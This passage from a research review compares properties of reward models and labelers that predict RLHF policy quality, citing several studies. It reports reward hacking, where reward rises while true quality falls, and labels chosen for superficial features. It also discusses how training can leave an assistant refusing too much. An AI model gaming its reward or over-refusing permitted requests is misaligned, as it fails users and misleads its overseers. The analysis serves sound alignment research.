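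High reward variance can't make up for low accuracy either. In a second experiment, the researchers used four public reward models to train several policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward.

### Errors that matter more than others

Accuracy weights every misranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors hardly affect training and a few even help. The formula for logits explains why some errors hardly matter. A response whose reward is wrong but still below the policy's average reward generally loses probability anyway. If the policy almost never writes a response, π(y) is close to zero, so the response's reward has little influence.

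The reward model errors that help training involve mediocre responses. Suppose the explanation deserves a reward of 1, the bare refusal 0.8 and the app −1, and the policy writes them with probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.68. The average reward is −0.42. The refusal's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.366 and the explanation's at only 0.028, because the policy writes so few explanations. Training therefore makes refusals more common, both overall and relative to explanations. If the reward model wrongly gave the refusal −1, the explanation's logit would rise while the refusal's fell slightly.

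Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough. They don't test this on harmlessness. If it applies there, perfectly accurate labels could still leave an assistant refusing too much, and a labeler that favours refusals would make the problem worse. But the theorem assumes that the responses have nothing in common. A mediocre response doesn't necessarily delay training when its internal representation is similar to that of the best response, and this may well be true of a refusal and a polite explanation.

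An instruction-following experiment by Shang and colleagues supports the theory. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to write responses that met two constraints at once, one of which might be starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model than the other, giving half the reward for meeting just one could teach the model only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both could then work better, though in some cases the half rewards worked and the stricter ones failed.

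The researchers also adjusted the accuracy measure so that a misranked pair does not count as an error when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. ArmoRM again supplied the true rewards.

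The theory suggests that a developer should first check a labeler's accuracy on pairs that contain the policy's most common responses. Overrating a common but mediocre response probably does more damage than misranking two bad ones.

### Picking a response and training a policy

Accuracy is a much better guide when a reward model only chooses among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method.

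*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models that score well on its benchmark also choose good responses on others. On most of its questions, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The safety questions test whether it prefers refusing or complying when each is appropriate. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question in seven other benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on those seven benchmarks, none of which measured harmlessness.

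Reward model accuracy predicted policy performance less consistently in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting model, the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which had an average benchmark score of 54.1. The least accurate reward models produced weaker policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good ones, with averages close to the 60.3 that Tülu 3 reaches with direct preference optimisation.

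Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. The researchers had built these on Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than a Tülu model, and they conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both descend from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a base model was not enough. The reward model seems to have needed a starting point closer to the policy. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed in kind from those used in reinforcement learning. Both problems fit Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading.

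The lineage result is only weak evidence about labelers, because a developer can build the reward model from the policy's starting checkpoint whichever model supplies the labels. The labeler's lineage could matter more with direct scoring, where the labeler's ratings serve as the reward.

### Starting a reward model from a base or tuned model

Developers also choose between base and tuned models when they pick a model to turn into a reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses "base model" for any starting checkpoint, and most of its comparison covers 40 chat models. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench accuracy by 3% to 14%.

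The researchers also applied the same reward-model training to the true base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to several models tuned from it. The table shows the accuracy of each resulting reward model on RewardBench.

| Starting checkpoint | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.7% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6% | 83.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning | 84.9% | 84.2% |
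| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 83.5% | 80.2% |

In this direct comparison within one lineage, tuning helped a great deal, especially on safety. Instruction tuning accounts for all of the gain in the Tülu models, since the later stages slightly lowered overall accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues used a small preference dataset, which gave the base version few examples to learn what the tuned versions had already learned. A larger dataset might narrow the gap.

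But the experiment compares starting points for reward models, not labelers. A developer could have a base model label the pairs and then train a tuned model on those labels. Ahrabian and colleagues also didn't train any policies. Malik and colleagues found that the least accurate reward models gave the weakest results, so a 20-point gap in safety accuracy might well affect a policy, but a gap of one or two points probably wouldn't.

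### Right labels for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose labels were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. They used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general tasks even as its reward rose.

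Lai and colleagues found a difference in the reasons models gave for their preference labels. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements is rewarded for writing more lists. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each reason with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct labels had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

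They calculated how often each reward model gave both the right label and a sound reason. For RRM-32B this was 74.7% × (1 − 0.59), or about 31%, and for Qwen3-14B it was about 44%. Across the reward models they used for training, this score correlated with the policies' average results at 0.95, while label accuracy correlated at only 0.37.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. Judging by the published scores, the correlations appear to come from seven reward models, which gives 95% intervals of about −0.53 to 0.88 for the lower correlation and 0.68 to 0.99 for the higher one, so the two overlap. Much of the difference also comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for accuracy with sound reasons. The remaining six are three versions each of two Qwen3 models, and the researchers had trained two of the six to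 give sound reasons. The results for policies cover science, mathematics, code and general conversation, but not harmlessness.

Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) got a similar result using explanations written by human experts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they split the explanations into separate points and counted how many of these matched a model's own reasons. One task asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response partly because that response had the heading "Under 100 Characters", whereas o3 checked the lengths.

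Training a reward model only to choose correctly made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues trained a second reward model to match the experts' reasons as well, then used both in RLHF. The policy trained with the second model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the first. Its gain on hard prompts was smaller and within the margin of error. But this is a single pair of reward models, and the second was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench against 75.7%, so some of the improvement may come from better labels.

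These findings apply to labelers more directly than the work on reward variance, because a reward model that reasons about a pair and names a winner is a labeler. A developer can't run the same check on a base model that only returns probabilities for two answers. The nearest equivalent would be to test that labeler with pairs that differ in just one feature, such as a bulleted list.

### Experiments that change only the labels

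The most direct evidence comes from changing only the labels. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for labeling summaries, and the labels that agreed with people two percentage points more often produced the better policy. Accuracy can therefore matter even between good sets of labels, though a comparison of two policies is weak evidence.

Wen and colleagues tested whether anything besides accuracy mattered in the labels that Llama base models produced with Internal Coherence Maximization. They made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had randomly placed errors. They put one set or the other into a Llama base model's prompt as worked examples and had it label new items. The model did substantially better with its own labels in every case. The researchers suspect that those labels fit the model's understanding of the task better.

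This shows that two equally accurate sets of labels can have different effects, but the result may not hold for large-scale training. If a quarter of the labels are wrong in a prompt with perhaps 160 examples, 40 random errors make the intended rule harder to work out. Over 100,000 comparisons, random errors mostly cancel out, unlike errors that follow a pattern, so they could become the less harmful kind. The test also used the same model to produce the labels and learn from them, and involved no reinforcement learning.

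In Wen and colleagues' Claude experiment, a policy trained with labels from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet improved about 2.5 times as fast on chat questions as one trained with human labels. Higher reward variance is one possible explanation, but the researchers didn't report the variance.

That experiment and Lee and colleagues' harmlessness study come closest to changing only the labeler and then measuring safety, but both compare a model's labels with human labels, not a base model's labels with a tuned model's. Lee and colleagues also did not report an over-refusal rate.

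### Ranking the predictors

The table ranks six properties by the strength of the evidence that they predict a trained policy's behaviour, not by the size of their effects.

| Property | Evidence from trained policies | Evidence from labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward variance | A theorem and controlled experiments | By inference only |
| 2. Accuracy | Low accuracy hurts, but differences among good reward models predict little | Lee and colleagues' two sets of labels |
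| 3. Error structure | A theorem, and two small studies of sound reasons | Wen and colleagues' equally accurate labels, with no policy |
| 4. Lineage | Large drops in one study, with one policy | By inference only |
| 5. Consistency | Indirect | Better label accuracy |
| 6. Calibration | A qualitative impression in *Constitutional AI* | Measured on labels, with no policy |

Reward variance comes first because there is a proof of why it matters, but high variance is desirable only if the rewards are also reasonably accurate. A developer can't calculate it from the labels alone. Measuring it requires a trained reward model and a sample of the policy's responses, perhaps ten for each of a few hundred prompts, which takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

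Accuracy and error structure are best considered together, because the kind of error a labeler makes explains much of what an accuracy figure leaves out. Accuracy ranks higher because researchers have tested it on far more models and, in Lee and colleagues' case, on the labels themselves. Lineage would rank higher if another team found the same drops with a different policy.

Consistency ranks low because the evidence for it covers only the labels, not the behaviour of models trained on them. Wen and colleagues found that removing the ban on contradictory labels almost always ruined the results on their helpfulness and harmlessness task, because the search gave every item the same label. Consistency can therefore be essential for getting usable labels from a base model, but this result doesn't show that the more consistent of two good labelers produces a better assistant.

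The last property, calibration, may have only a modest effect. If a tuned labeler's log-odds are all too large by the same factor, a developer can remove that factor by putting the rewards on a common scale, without recalibrating the labeler. But rescaling would not remove overconfidence that varies between topics. If a labeler were badly overconfident about medical questions but well calibrated about everything else, its medical judgements, including the wrong ones, would have too much influence on the policy.
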